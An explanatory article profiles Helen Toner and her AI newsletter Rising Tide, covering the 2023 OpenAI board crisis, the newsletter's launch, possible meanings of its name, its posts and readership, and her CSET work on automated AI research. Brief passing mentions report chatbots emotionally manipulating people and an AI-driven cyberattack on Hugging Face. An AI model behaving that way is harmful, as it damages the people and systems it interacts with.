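# Rising Tide, Helen Toner's Substack: Its Launch, Name and Editorial Aims

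## Helen Toner's career and the launch of Rising Tide in April 2025

Rising Tide is a free newsletter about advanced artificial intelligence that Helen Toner, an Australian researcher of AI policy, began publishing on Substack on 1 April 2025. Toner directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington that she helped to found in 2019. Many people know her better for serving on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, an unpaid, part-time post she held alongside her CSET job from September 2021 until November 2023. She was one of four directors who voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board. Other people usually mention this episode when they introduce the newsletter, so readers may assume that it led her to start writing it.

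### From Open Philanthropy to the OpenAI board

Toner studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne and later took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown, according to her official CSET biography. She came to AI through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation where she happened to be on staff when it wanted to expand its work on the subject around 2016. She became more or less the main person there thinking about AI policy, she recalled in Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), a podcast interview released a month before the newsletter.

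At the time she thought she was late, because deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, had taken off in 2012 and the field was very active by 2016. She told the podcaster Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* that she joined anyway for historical reasons. Huge new technologies tend to change society, often for better and for worse at once. AI seemed likely to do this within her lifetime, and she wanted work that could help the change go well. She told Labenz that she had never started from the belief that AI was definitely going to kill everyone.

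The national security side of the subject interested her most, and it led her to China. She lived in Beijing for most of 2018, studying the language intensively and learning about the country's AI sector, as she writes in the newsletter's About text, reproduced in Newsletterly's *Helen Toner*. She was also a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI during that time. At the start of 2019 she moved to Washington to help set up CSET, whose founders were betting that policymakers would soon need more and better analysis of AI and national security. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Toner said that a centre for this had been a fairly novel idea in 2019. CSET's staff write for policymakers rather than academic journals. CSET also employs data scientists and translators, which enabled it to examine almost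 3,000 Chinese military tenders to identify the military's AI suppliers.

OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment to its board on 8 September 2021. Altman welcomed her "understanding of the global AI landscape with an emphasis on safety", and Greg Brockman, then chairman, praised her thinking about long-term risks. Toner herself guesses that OpenAI invited her because few people then had several years of experience in AI policy, fewer still had also spent time in China, and she had for years taken artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. AGI is a disputed term for AI about as capable as humans across most tasks. She told Labenz that when OpenAI set out to build AGI, people did not discuss it in polite society, including among machine learning researchers.

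The OpenAI board Toner joined was unusual. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in 2019 so it could raise capital, but the nonprofit's board still governed everything, and its duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. The independent directors, including Toner, held no equity. In principle, the board could therefore act against investors' wishes, a power that was tested in November 2023.

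### The crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. The board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its ability to do its job. The four directors behind the decision were Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, which he runs, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Brockman lost the chairmanship in the same announcement and resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023).

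The four gave no further explanation, and Altman's allies took advantage of their silence. *Helen Toner*, a TIME profile (Perrigo, 2024), describes how venture capitalists, Microsoft (OpenAI's biggest investor) and most of OpenAI's employees, who stood to lose much of the value of their equity, joined a campaign to bring him back. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Altman was chief executive again five days after the firing. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

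Critics faulted the execution at least as much as the decision itself. A commentary from the business school IMD, written while the story was still unfolding, described an air of "desperate amateurishness". OpenAI's new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and the review gave this criticism some support. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns, and had not expected its decision to destabilise the company.

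Two years later, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put the charge of naivety to Toner directly. She replied that she understood why it looked that way from outside and had accepted that she could not convey the view from inside. She said the board had considered nearly every step that people say it should have, and had good reasons for not taking those steps. She stands by the big decisions, among what she called hundreds of small ones made that weekend. Her account is hard to assess because she does not give most of the reasons, and her critics are unlikely to take it on trust.

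### What Toner has said since, and what she cannot say

Toner gave her first public account of Altman's firing in a December 2023 interview with the Wall Street Journal. She said the directors had fired him "to strengthen OpenAI" and make it better able to carry out its mission (quoted in Fortune, 2023). She also accused the company of trying to intimidate her into reinstating him.

She was much more specific in May 2024. First she and McCauley published an article in The Economist. They stood by the decision to remove Altman, as Business Insider reported, and argued from their experience that AI companies cannot be left to govern themselves, least of all under the pressure of very large profits. Two days later came an interview on The TED AI Show, a podcast, which Fortune (2024) covered. There Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events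 and in some cases lied outright. She gave examples:

- The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT.
- Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment vehicle.
- He had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.
- After she published a paper that he thought harmful to OpenAI, he lied to other directors in an attempt to push her off the board.

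She also said that two executives came to the board in October 2023 with screenshots they offered as evidence of lying and manipulation. Gizmodo highlighted this part of the interview.

Altman answered that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two members of the new board, rejected the claims and pointed to WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But the same review also found that the old board had acted within its discretion and had described its reasons accurately in the November statement. OpenAI never published the full report.

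The most careful sceptical reading is a forum post, *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, which takes her claims one at a time. It accepts her claim about ChatGPT but doubts its importance, since the underlying model had been available to developers for months and nobody expected the chatbot to become famous. It also notes that Toner was the only named source for the alleged lie about her board seat, and that no documents had come out. That objection was fair in 2024 but is weaker now. In May 2026 Sutskever testified that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The memo shows that a second director had put the general charge in writing before the firing, though it does not prove the story about Toner's seat.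 Altman testified a day after Sutskever and denied being dishonest.

Toner has not told the full story, and she gave Labenz several reasons. As a former director, she still has duties of confidentiality that former employees do not. Legal proceedings were under way, so opponents could look for small inconsistencies between her statements, and she thought she might have to testify under oath. A fuller account would also involve people who had spoken to her in confidence. She added that she had left out a lot of almost boring detail, but no deep, dark secret.

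Because of confidentiality, Toner waited more than a year to deny a Reuters story about the firing. The story, published soon after the firing, linked it to a letter from employees about a breakthrough in a research project called Q*. Toner told Labenz that the story was "totally false". The board knew of the research but received no such letter. A denial would have touched on work that OpenAI had not yet made public, so she spoke only after the company had released the resulting models, o1 and o3.

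Elon Musk, who had funded OpenAI in its early years, sued the company for abandoning its founding purpose, and jurors in Oakland watched Toner's video deposition in May 2026. According to the Daily Journal, she attributed Altman's firing to "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, and said she had been used to the board not being informed about things. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about Musk's grievances, so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

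### A changed reputation

Perrigo called Toner a "formerly obscure expert in AI governance" whom policymakers around the world listened to after the crisis. She told him that more senior officials had asked for her views in 2024 than in any earlier year. On the West Coast, she told 80,000 Hours, she is much more likely to meet people who know her only from the board and have no idea what she does with most of her time. In Washington, she still meets people who know CSET's work but have never heard of her.

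Toner thinks this split helped her during the crisis. She was the only director with strong professional roots outside the West Coast, so people in Silicon Valley could not ruin her reputation everywhere. She believes this is also why she has been able to speak more openly than the other directors. She told Clearer Thinking that many people in and around OpenAI had bad things to say about a powerful person but feared the consequences of saying them.

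Toner said in the same interview that within hours of the firing, people had settled on the idea that a frightened board had chosen safety over progress, which she calls "not at all connected to reality". WilmerHale's review supports her on this point, finding that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision.

### The launch week

Toner was already preparing the newsletter when she recorded her conversation with Labenz, which he released later in April 2025. She had shared with him a draft post about timelines, meaning estimates of how soon human-level or more capable AI will arrive. She told him its working title and said she hoped the Substack would be live and the post published by the time the episode came out.

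Helen Toner launched *Rising Tide* on 1 April 2025 with a post titled *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Two more followed on 3 and 5 April, according to her archive of *Rising Tide* (2025). The 3 April post was about whether developers can reliably direct an advanced AI system. In the 5 April post, she argued that keeping dangerous AI capabilities in few hands is the wrong way to prevent misuse. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the first post, incorrectly titled *Long Timelines to Advanced AI Have Changed My Mind*, which includes a short welcome note. In it, Toner told readers that she was publishing three posts that week to celebrate the launch and that new ones would be "more intermittent" afterwards. The next post came on 23 April.

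Others introduced the newsletter by mentioning Toner's time on OpenAI's board. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers follow AI risk, someone shared the opening post under the heading *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*. *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, the link post on the related forum LessWrong, has the same description. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, called her a "former OpenAI board member" in its audio version, *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*. Labenz told his listeners that the general public knew her best for "temporarily firing Sam Altman", but added that she had worked on AI policy for five years before joining the board. When she took charge of CSET in September 2025, Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025) still opened with the failed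 effort to oust Altman.

### Did the crisis lead to the newsletter?

The first post appeared more than sixteen months after Altman's removal. This sequence does not show that the crisis led Toner to start the newsletter, and she appears never to have said publicly that it did. She comes closest to stating a motive in her About text, where she calls the newsletter an experiment and explains it by reference to her work at CSET. The text's biographical lines mention CSET, Beijing and Open Philanthropy but not OpenAI. Little can be inferred from the omission, since she may have been tired of the subject. Perrigo had already found her reluctant to discuss it in 2024.

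The crisis very probably helped the newsletter find readers. People who shared the first post singled out her role in the crisis, and a policy researcher little known outside Washington would have had a slower start. But this does not explain why she wanted to write.

The first of Rising Tide's three launch posts is about how to prepare for very advanced AI that may arrive within decades or sooner, a question Toner had been working on since 2016. None of the three is about the firing, and she does not seem to have started the Substack to answer the public story about it. She had already given her side in the Wall Street Journal, The Economist and The TED AI Show, and she told Labenz that she had been as detailed as she could be in the last of these. Her duties of confidentiality apply on Substack too.

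## What the name suggests and what the newsletter is for

Toner describes Rising Tide as "intermittent thoughts on navigating the transition to a world with extremely advanced AI systems". "Extremely advanced AI systems" is a roundabout way of saying AGI. Toner explained in her first post that experts use "AGI" in such different ways that it confuses more than it clarifies. She would mostly write "advanced AI" or "human-level AI" instead, and she saw the vagueness of "human-level AI" as an advantage.

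Toner reveals more about the newsletter's purpose in its About text. She introduces herself through her "real job", AI and national security policy at CSET, and calls the newsletter "an experiment" in which she will think in public, share more speculative ideas and take up topics that "aren't squarely within CSET's focus on national security". She then promises to keep publishing "rigorous, objective, carefully reviewed, high-quality work with CSET". She seems to be addressing both subscribers, who can infer that the posts do not go through CSET's review, and people who rely on CSET, who can be sure that the posts will not replace its reports.

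### What the newsletter lets her do

Thinking in public means letting readers see ideas before they are finished. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the transcript of an October 2025 talk, Toner called her remarks on the implications "the most tentative part" and asked the audience for other ideas. Before posting the transcript, she inserted a new paragraph and labelled it as an addition. In it she argued that if AI stays uneven, anyone who hopes to use it for safety research or for defence against attacks should push those uses now and not wait for better systems. At CSET, reviewers would presumably question an afterthought like this before anyone outside saw it.

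The newsletter also includes ideas that have little evidence yet. At the end of a talk that she posted in June 2025, Toner suggested that future AI might resemble a market or a bureaucracy. Unlike a tool, it would keep going when its user put it down, and it would make sense to ask what it was optimising for, even if it was not a mind. She offered this as a possible way of thinking and cited no study. CSET had little work of this kind. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), an interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, she said that the centre had done a lot on scaling and on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) but not "the 'OMG AGI' work". A post like her May 2025 search for a "dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" would have been an odd fit at CSET.

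The archive fits her third purpose, writing on topics outside national security, less well. Some of the first eight posts clearly fall outside that field, such as a guest essay by Miranda Bogen, who runs an AI governance lab, on how personalised AI repeats the mistakes of social media. But Toner also wrote about the misuse of AI, where the standard worries are bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and about a plan to build AI supercomputers in the United Arab Emirates. Both subjects are well within CSET's remit.

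In those cases she can take sides more freely. CSET has published a toolkit on biological risks from AI, and Toner told ChinaTalk that it was meant to broaden a debate too narrowly focused on controlling AI models, by setting out a full range of policy options. She argues along similar lines in Rising Tide, but her post is titled "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse". Her post on the Emirates is subtitled "The shameless spin around Stargate UAE", and CSET would probably not put either phrase on the cover of a report.

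### Possible meanings of the name

Toner appears never to have explained the name publicly, so any account of its meaning is a guess, though her writing can make a guess more or less plausible.

The simplest guess is that the tide is AI capability, rising across many kinds of work at once. Others use the phrase this way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a "general rising tide of automation appearing in most places" in a paper from MIT's FutureTech group. A critic replied in the Substack post *Rising Tides* that Clark had chosen the most optimistic reading, since the researchers repeatedly say near-perfect performance on most text-based tasks may still be years away.

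Toner's tagline fits this guess fairly well. She writes of a transition to a world with extremely advanced AI, and a tide comes in gradually, whether or not the people on the shore are ready. "Navigating" is also a nautical word, but policy writers use it so often that it is weak evidence for the guess.

A well-known earlier version of the image comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), who likened the advance of computers to a flood that overtakes human abilities in one field after another. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he estimated that matching the brain's overall performance would take about 100 trillion instructions per second, a level he expected cheap computers to reach in the 2020s. The physicist Max Tegmark later drew the scene for his book *Life 3.0*. The caption, reproduced on the LifeArchitect.ai page *AI* (2023), describes a "landscape of human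 competence" in which elevation represents how difficult a task is for computers and sea level represents what they can already do. Toner may well know the picture, but there seems to be no public evidence that she took the name from it.

The image of an evenly rising tide fits poorly with Toner's later writing, which by October 2025 stressed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI abilities. To illustrate it, she drew on her chemical engineering degree and showed her audience a simulation of a box in which hot fluid rises from a plate at the bottom and cold fluid sinks from a plate at the top. The whole box eventually reaches one temperature, but long before that the fluid forms swirls and intense hot and cold patches, and the blending would not necessarily be apparent from the position of a single molecule. She called the contrast "smooth asymptotes vs. transition turbulence". She allowed that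 AI may in the long run become better than people at most things, but said that the order in which its abilities arrive affects who holds power along the way and who can manage the situation.

Moravec's flood describes uneven progress better than a plain tide does. The water rises evenly but the ground is uneven, so at any moment some tasks are deep under water while others near them are still dry. That is close to the jagged frontier in Toner's talk, where some tasks are easy for AI and others are impossible, even though they look equally hard to people. But she chose the name at least six months before the talk, so there is no reason to expect it to match her later arguments.

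The tide could also be the spread of AI to more people. In her interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Toner told Labenz that building the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, while any particular capability gets cheaper once someone has achieved it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently matched American models at a lower price, with a lag of one to nine months, depending on the models compared. This pattern of falling costs was also the basis of her 5 April post, the third of launch week, on adaptation buffers, the time society has to prepare before a new capability becomes cheap and common. This reading therefore fits what she was writing when the newsletter started. The tagline doesn't particularly support it, since the tagline is about how advanced AI becomes and does not mention price or access.

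Labenz seems to have taken the name as a reference to the proverb "a rising tide lifts all boats", meaning that growth benefits everyone. In his introduction, he asked listeners to recall the newsletter's name and said it should not surprise them that Toner is "definitely not an AI decel" (slang for someone who wants to slow AI down). He did not explain the connection or attribute it to Toner.

Her own writing gives the proverb limited support. The subtitle of the May 2025 post begins with "embracing creativity, risk-taking, and competition", which sounds optimistic, but continues with "staying clear-eyed about risks". The proverb also doesn't fit her view that huge new technologies often do good and harm at once. The tagline is neutral about who will benefit. Rising capability is the reading her own words support best, provided it doesn't imply that capability rises at the same speed everywhere.

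### One subject in two places

Toner has covered the automation of AI research both in the newsletter and at CSET, so the topic shows how she divides her work between them. AI systems already do part of the work of building better ones. If they came to do all of it, each generation might speed up work on the next, until capabilities grew faster than people could follow. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

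Toner discussed the subject in one part of a three-part talk on 30 May 2025, at an AI policy conference run by the research organisation FAR.AI. A month later she posted a transcript, which she describes as lightly edited, under the title *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025). She is the only author, and she mentions no other check on the text in that description.

In the talk, Toner gave a handful of examples as evidence. Google had used AlphaEvolve, a system containing its own language models, to speed up the training of a Gemini model by about 1 per cent. Ajeya Cotra, a former colleague of Toner's, had informally asked machine learning researchers and engineers how much AI tools helped them. Junior people reported productivity gains of 10 to 150 per cent, and senior people reported 2 to 30 per cent. The lead engineer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had said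 on a podcast that Claude wrote around 80 per cent of the tool's code.

She then listed what might slow things down. People have to check the output for errors, the systems may lack the judgement to choose good research questions, and some ideas need testing in the real world. She was not sure that any of these obstacles would last. "I think it's a wait-and-see situation," she concluded.

CSET held a closed-door workshop on the same subject in July 2025. It lasted a day and a half, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The results appeared the following January in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The paper has fourteen authors, six of whom organised the workshop or led the drafting. The fourteen include people from Microsoft, the RAND Corporation and the AI safety group Redwood Research, and a former office director at DARPA,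 the Pentagon's research agency.

Toner and colleagues also rely on anecdotes, so their evidence differs less from the About text than one might expect. A successful machine learning researcher told the workshop that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Readers cannot check either story because neither man is named. But Toner and colleagues also cite published research, including a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down, and give sources in endnotes.

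They also do something that a short talk could hardly do, and work out why experts disagree. They describe four ways in which automation could go:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research. The gain in productivity starts at perhaps 20 per cent and climbs to tenfold, a hundredfold and then a thousandfold, because faster progress soon removes whatever was holding it back.
- **Fizzle.** AI again does a growing share, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next one, and capabilities level off fairly early.
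- **Amdahl's law.** This is a principle from computer science: speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less if other parts stay slow. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, say, while people still have to invent new research programmes.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence against their view. Toner and her co-authors give the example of AI models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software that developers will soon fix. In May, Toner had told her audience that time would tell which bottlenecks were real. After the workshop, she and her co-authors concluded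 that new data might not settle the matter in advance, so an intelligence explosion could be hard to predict or rule out. They still proposed fourteen indicators to watch, including the length of the tasks AI can complete and the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release.

Neither the talk nor the CSET report contains a forecast. The workshop participants disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and they did not settle on strong policy recommendations. The report therefore offers policymakers options, mostly ways to get more information out of AI companies. It is firmer than the talk about extreme scenarios. Workshop participants broadly agreed that these are possible and warrant "preparatory action now", while Toner had only asked the audience at her talk to take the arguments on both sides seriously.

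The contrast is partly because the CSET report is later, much longer and on a single subject. But the report also cannot give Toner's personal view, so readers can't tell from it which of the four models she finds most likely. She is more open about this when she speaks for herself. She told ChinaTalk that rapid progress without jaggedness "could still happen, although it's not my best guess". In her October talk, she described the belief that automated research will fix all of AI's weaknesses as a typical example of expecting jaggedness to disappear, but added that the people who hold it might be right.

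### Individual brands and CSET's

Toner told ChinaTalk about a "trend toward individual brands over institutional ones" in how policy research reaches people, and said that CSET was working out what to do about it. She said some of her colleagues were eager to try, while others, especially those who came from the intelligence services, would rather be shot than go on Twitter. She was talking about her staff, not Rising Tide, but a newsletter under her own name, with her employer in the About text, looks like an example of the trend.

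She also had a clear idea of what an institution can do that an individual cannot. CSET's data team has used language models to identify which names in a huge body of text refer to the same organisation, so that "Google London" and "DeepMind" both count as Google. A team can test several models for this task and validate the results. An institution's name also helps with officials. One government agency told CSET that its explainer on terms such as "generative AI" had directly influenced the wording of an important policy document. Officials can also share links to CSET's reports because they are public, whereas internal reports are often classified.

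The newsletter also helps Toner with a more personal difficulty, which she described to Schneider as having her "feet in two worlds". She comes from the AI safety community, where many people think AGI may arrive soon and could be catastrophic, but most of her team at CSET is not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced of this. On Substack she can write about superhuman AI without committing sceptical colleagues to her premises. When she posted the October talk, she warned readers that she had written it for people who expect very powerful AI quite soon. She guessed that her wider readership might lean the other way and take jaggedness to mean that little will happen, and she pointed those readers to a passage where she says otherwise.

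The line between the two outlets has been moving. Toner told ChinaTalk that the gulf between the systems researchers could test and hypothetical worries about AGI used to be giant but had narrowed within two years. Researchers can now study current systems and extrapolate from them, which suits CSET's evidence-based methods, and she was hiring someone to work on the most advanced AI. Her first Substack post was about the possibility that AGI or superintelligence will come soon enough to matter for policy. She said CSET should consider that possibility too, though the result would not be "CSET predicts AGI in 2027".

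## How often it publishes and who reads it

Toner published nine posts on Rising Tide in 2025, eight of them before the end of July. No tenth had appeared by spring 2026.

| Date | Post | Author | Format | Likes, 2025 | Likes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | "Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short | Toner | Essay | 121 | 161 |
| 3 April 2025 | The core challenge of AI alignment is "steerability" | Toner | Essay | 56 | – |
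| 5 April 2025 | Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse | Toner | Essay | 78 | – |
| 23 April 2025 | 2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026 | Toner | Essay | 98 | – |
| 12 May 2025 | In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI | Toner | Essay | 57 | – |
| 6 June 2025 | Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually | Toner | Essay | 186 | 193 |
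| 30 June 2025 | Unresolved debates about the future of AI | Toner | Talk transcript | 350 | 374 |
| 21 July 2025 | Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook | Miranda Bogen | Guest essay | 58 | 64 |
| November or December 2025 | Taking Jaggedness Seriously | Toner | Talk transcript | – | 182 |

The first eight publication dates and the 2025 like counts come from a version of Toner's archive page that predates the ninth post. The later counts come from Longterm Wiki, which copied the first post in March 2026, and Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory that lists the four latest issues of Toner's newsletter with their likes.

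### A post every three weeks

After launch week, Toner posted about every three weeks, with gaps of 18, 19, 25, 24 and 21 days between 5 April and 21 July. She had told subscribers to expect only intermittent posts and seems never to have announced a schedule, so the regularity may be an accident. The directory Reletter lists the newsletter as weekly, which has not been true since the launch.

The type of post changed before publication slowed. The first six posts were essays by Toner. The next three were a transcript of a talk she had given a month earlier, a guest essay by Bogen and, after a long gap, another transcript. As far as the directories show, Toner has published no new essay of her own on Rising Tide since 6 June 2025. A transcript usually takes less work than an essay, even with the notes and extra paragraph she added to the ninth post. She may already have been short of time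 in June, or she may just have had a good talk available.

The ninth post, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, is harder to date. Reletter lists it as five months old and Bogen's July essay as nine months old, so the listing must date from about April or early May 2026, and the post from November or early December 2025. This fits Toner's introduction, which places the talk in early October and says she still hoped to publish "at least a couple of posts" before the end of the year.

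She apparently did not manage it. Reletter lists no posts after the jaggedness post. In May 2026, Newsletterly, another directory, listed her last post as five months old and marked the newsletter inactive, though Toner has not said that she has stopped. She may have posted again later in 2026, but there is no clear sign of it.

### The move to run CSET

At the top of the ninth post, Toner attributed the slowdown to her new role at CSET, which she called exciting in all respects "except as regards the poasting, alas" ("poasting" is internet slang for posting). She still expected to have thoughts she would want to publish on Substack, but less often.

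Toner took over from Dewey Murdick as interim executive director of CSET on 2 September 2025, according to the centre's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She had been director of strategy and foundational research grants, helping to set the centre's long-term priorities and running a multimillion-dollar programme of technical grants. CSET still called her interim director on 22 April 2026. Her title is executive director in her staff biography, which lists an interview from August 2026, so the post became permanent some time after that April date.

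Her explanation is convincing, though the timing doesn't fit it perfectly. By 2 September, six weeks had passed since Bogen's essay, twice the usual gap, and nine weeks since anything by Toner herself. Preparing to take over and the summer may each explain some of the delay.

From September 2025 Toner had a research centre to run, and writing for a personal newsletter was presumably among the easier things to put off. Public appearances alone don't explain the slowdown, because she had kept up the three-week rhythm while making several earlier that year. In May she testified before a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee on the security and transparency of the most advanced American AI. Over the next two months CSET also recorded her contributions to articles in WIRED and HuffPost and an interview on Bloomberg TV.

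### Where she wrote and spoke in 2026

Toner continued to appear in the media after the posts stopped. In the first months of 2026 she appeared on CNN at least twice, once to discuss the global AI race and once about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI. The New York Times included her views in an article on the same dispute. ABC's Nightline interviewed her about AI safety, including how chatbots emotionally manipulate people. In June she joined a discussion at CNBC's summit for chief executives, and in August she gave an interview to 7.30, a current affairs programme in her native Australia.

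On 22 April she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. The hearing was about the theft of American AI technology, according to PulseAugur's *CSET Director Helen Toner Testifies Before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), a machine-written summary of CSET's press release. By its account, she recommended sharing threat intelligence and monitoring misuse of AI models, alongside efforts to keep the American lead in technology. Around the same time she contributed to a South China Morning Post article on distillation, a technique for training one AI model on the outputs of another. American officials and companies worried that Chinese firms were using it to copy American systems.

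On Rising Tide, Toner chose her own subjects and could write as much as she liked. When she spoke to journalists and committees, they chose the subject, usually because something had just happened, and a news article may quote an expert for only a sentence or two.

The closest thing to a newsletter post was a commentary in Fortune on 28 July 2026, about an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. The headline called the attack "just a matter of time" and said it exposed a "huge blind spot in AI policy". Regulators concentrate on testing AI systems before release, but according to CSET's summary, Toner argued that oversight must also cover advanced systems that companies use internally. She and her co-authors had raised a related concern in CSET's January workshop report.

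Publishing the commentary in Fortune instead of on Rising Tide gave Toner a professional editor and business readers who had probably never heard of the newsletter. It seems to have been a one-off, since Fortune's author page for her lists no other articles.

CSET's page on Toner lists op-eds, testimony, reports and dozens of interviews, but none of the nine Substack posts. Neither her biography there nor the announcement of her appointment mentions Rising Tide. CSET may have wanted to keep its own work separate from hers, as she does in the newsletter's About text. As a result, someone who looks her up through her employer will not learn that the newsletter exists.

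### Subscribers, likes and comments

Rising Tide had over 6,000 subscribers on 20 March 2026, according to the subscription box that Longterm Wiki copied along with the first post. The figure is a rough guide to readership, because some subscribers never open the emails and other people read on the website without signing up. Toner evidently expects a good share of subscribers to read by email, because she warned them that the jaggedness transcript was too long for their inboxes. A single count also can't show whether people unsubscribed or kept joining after the posts stopped.

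Likes give some idea of which posts people preferred. In the older version of the archive, the first eight posts had 1,004 likes and 144 comments in total. More than half the likes went to the two posts from June, the transcript on unresolved debates (350) and the post on supercomputers in the United Arab Emirates (186). No other post had more than 121.

The two posts have little in common. One is an overview of three large questions about AI, useful to somebody who wants to catch up, and the other attacks a deal that was then in the news. More subscribers by June would help explain both results, but Bogen's guest essay three weeks later received only 58 likes. Readers may have subscribed for Toner's own views, or may have been less interested in Bogen's subject, personalised AI, but one guest essay is too little evidence to tell.

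Comments follow a different pattern from likes. The May post on a dynamist vision for AI had the second-lowest number of likes, 57, but the second-highest number of comments, 20. Readers seem to have found it worth discussing even when they did not click "like". The numbers are small, though, and the comments may include Toner's own replies.

The first post kept gaining readers long after publication. By March 2026 it had 161 likes, a third more than in the older archive, while likes on the much more popular June transcript rose only 7 per cent by spring. People who recommend the newsletter probably send newcomers to the first post. BlueDot Impact has also used it in its AI safety courses, so each new group of students may add a few readers.

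### Readers in AI safety, and the others

The readers who are easiest to identify already follow AI closely, like the forum members who shared the first post. On Substack, the AI researcher Ruiqi Zhong recommends Rising Tide along with the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jack Clark's *Import AI*, and *Musings on the Alignment Problem* by Jan Leike, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, also recommends Toner's newsletter.

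Podcasts brought the newsletter to a somewhat wider audience. Labenz mentioned it on his show in April 2025. That autumn ChinaTalk, whose listeners are more interested in China and technology policy, described Toner as CSET's new director "who substacks at Rising Tide".

Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, cites Rising Tide's first post on its page about what short timelines mean for policy, but gives the post a credibility rating of two out of five. The site bases the rating on the post's publisher, Substack, rather than on Toner's argument. Readers who judge work this way would presumably trust the same argument more in a CSET report.

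At least some readers engage with the details. In the jaggedness talk, Toner doubted that laboratory work becomes purely cognitive just because an expert could advise on it by video call. Her husband is a chemist, and she described how much his research depends on building and tinkering with parts. One commenter who had helped teach an electronics lab course over Zoom during the pandemic had found it "damn near impossible". Another reader thanked her for being so "human/friendly".

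In her note to the jaggedness talk, Toner guessed that her readers are more sceptical than the people who heard it at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. When she asked that audience who used AI for advice on important things in their work or life, nearly everyone raised a hand, which she said was probably more than in most rooms. For conversations with people who dislike the idea of AGI, she suggested asking what would happen if AI just kept getting better, rather than arguing about the term.

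Toner's guess doesn't match the visible evidence very well, since the people who recommend and share Rising Tide look much more like the audience in Berkeley. She could still be right, because most of the 6,000 subscribers leave no trace on the forums and recommendation lists where enthusiasts are visible. The OpenAI board crisis had also made her known to many people with no special interest in AGI. She offered the guess only as a suspicion and cited no survey.

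It is even harder to tell how many policymakers read the newsletter. Some very likely do, since Toner testifies to Congress and advises officials. One agency credited a CSET explainer with changing a document, but no official seems to have said the same of a post in the newsletter. Likes and subscriber totals don't show where readers work. Substack shows writers their subscribers' email addresses, so Toner may have a rough idea of how many use government accounts, but she has not published a breakdown. Officials who read it privately would probably sign up with a personal address.

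## The subjects it returns to

Four of the nine posts on Rising Tide are about how fast AI will advance and at which tasks. Two are about controlling AI and preventing its misuse, and three are about who gains power from it. Toner does not group them this way, and the subjects overlap because the speed of progress affects nearly everything else she discusses.

### The pace and shape of AI progress

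In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner describes a disagreement that used to make sense. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years, so they wanted to start right away on safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies. People with "long timelines" saw no sign of it coming within about thirty years and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and other problems of existing systems. As late as 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

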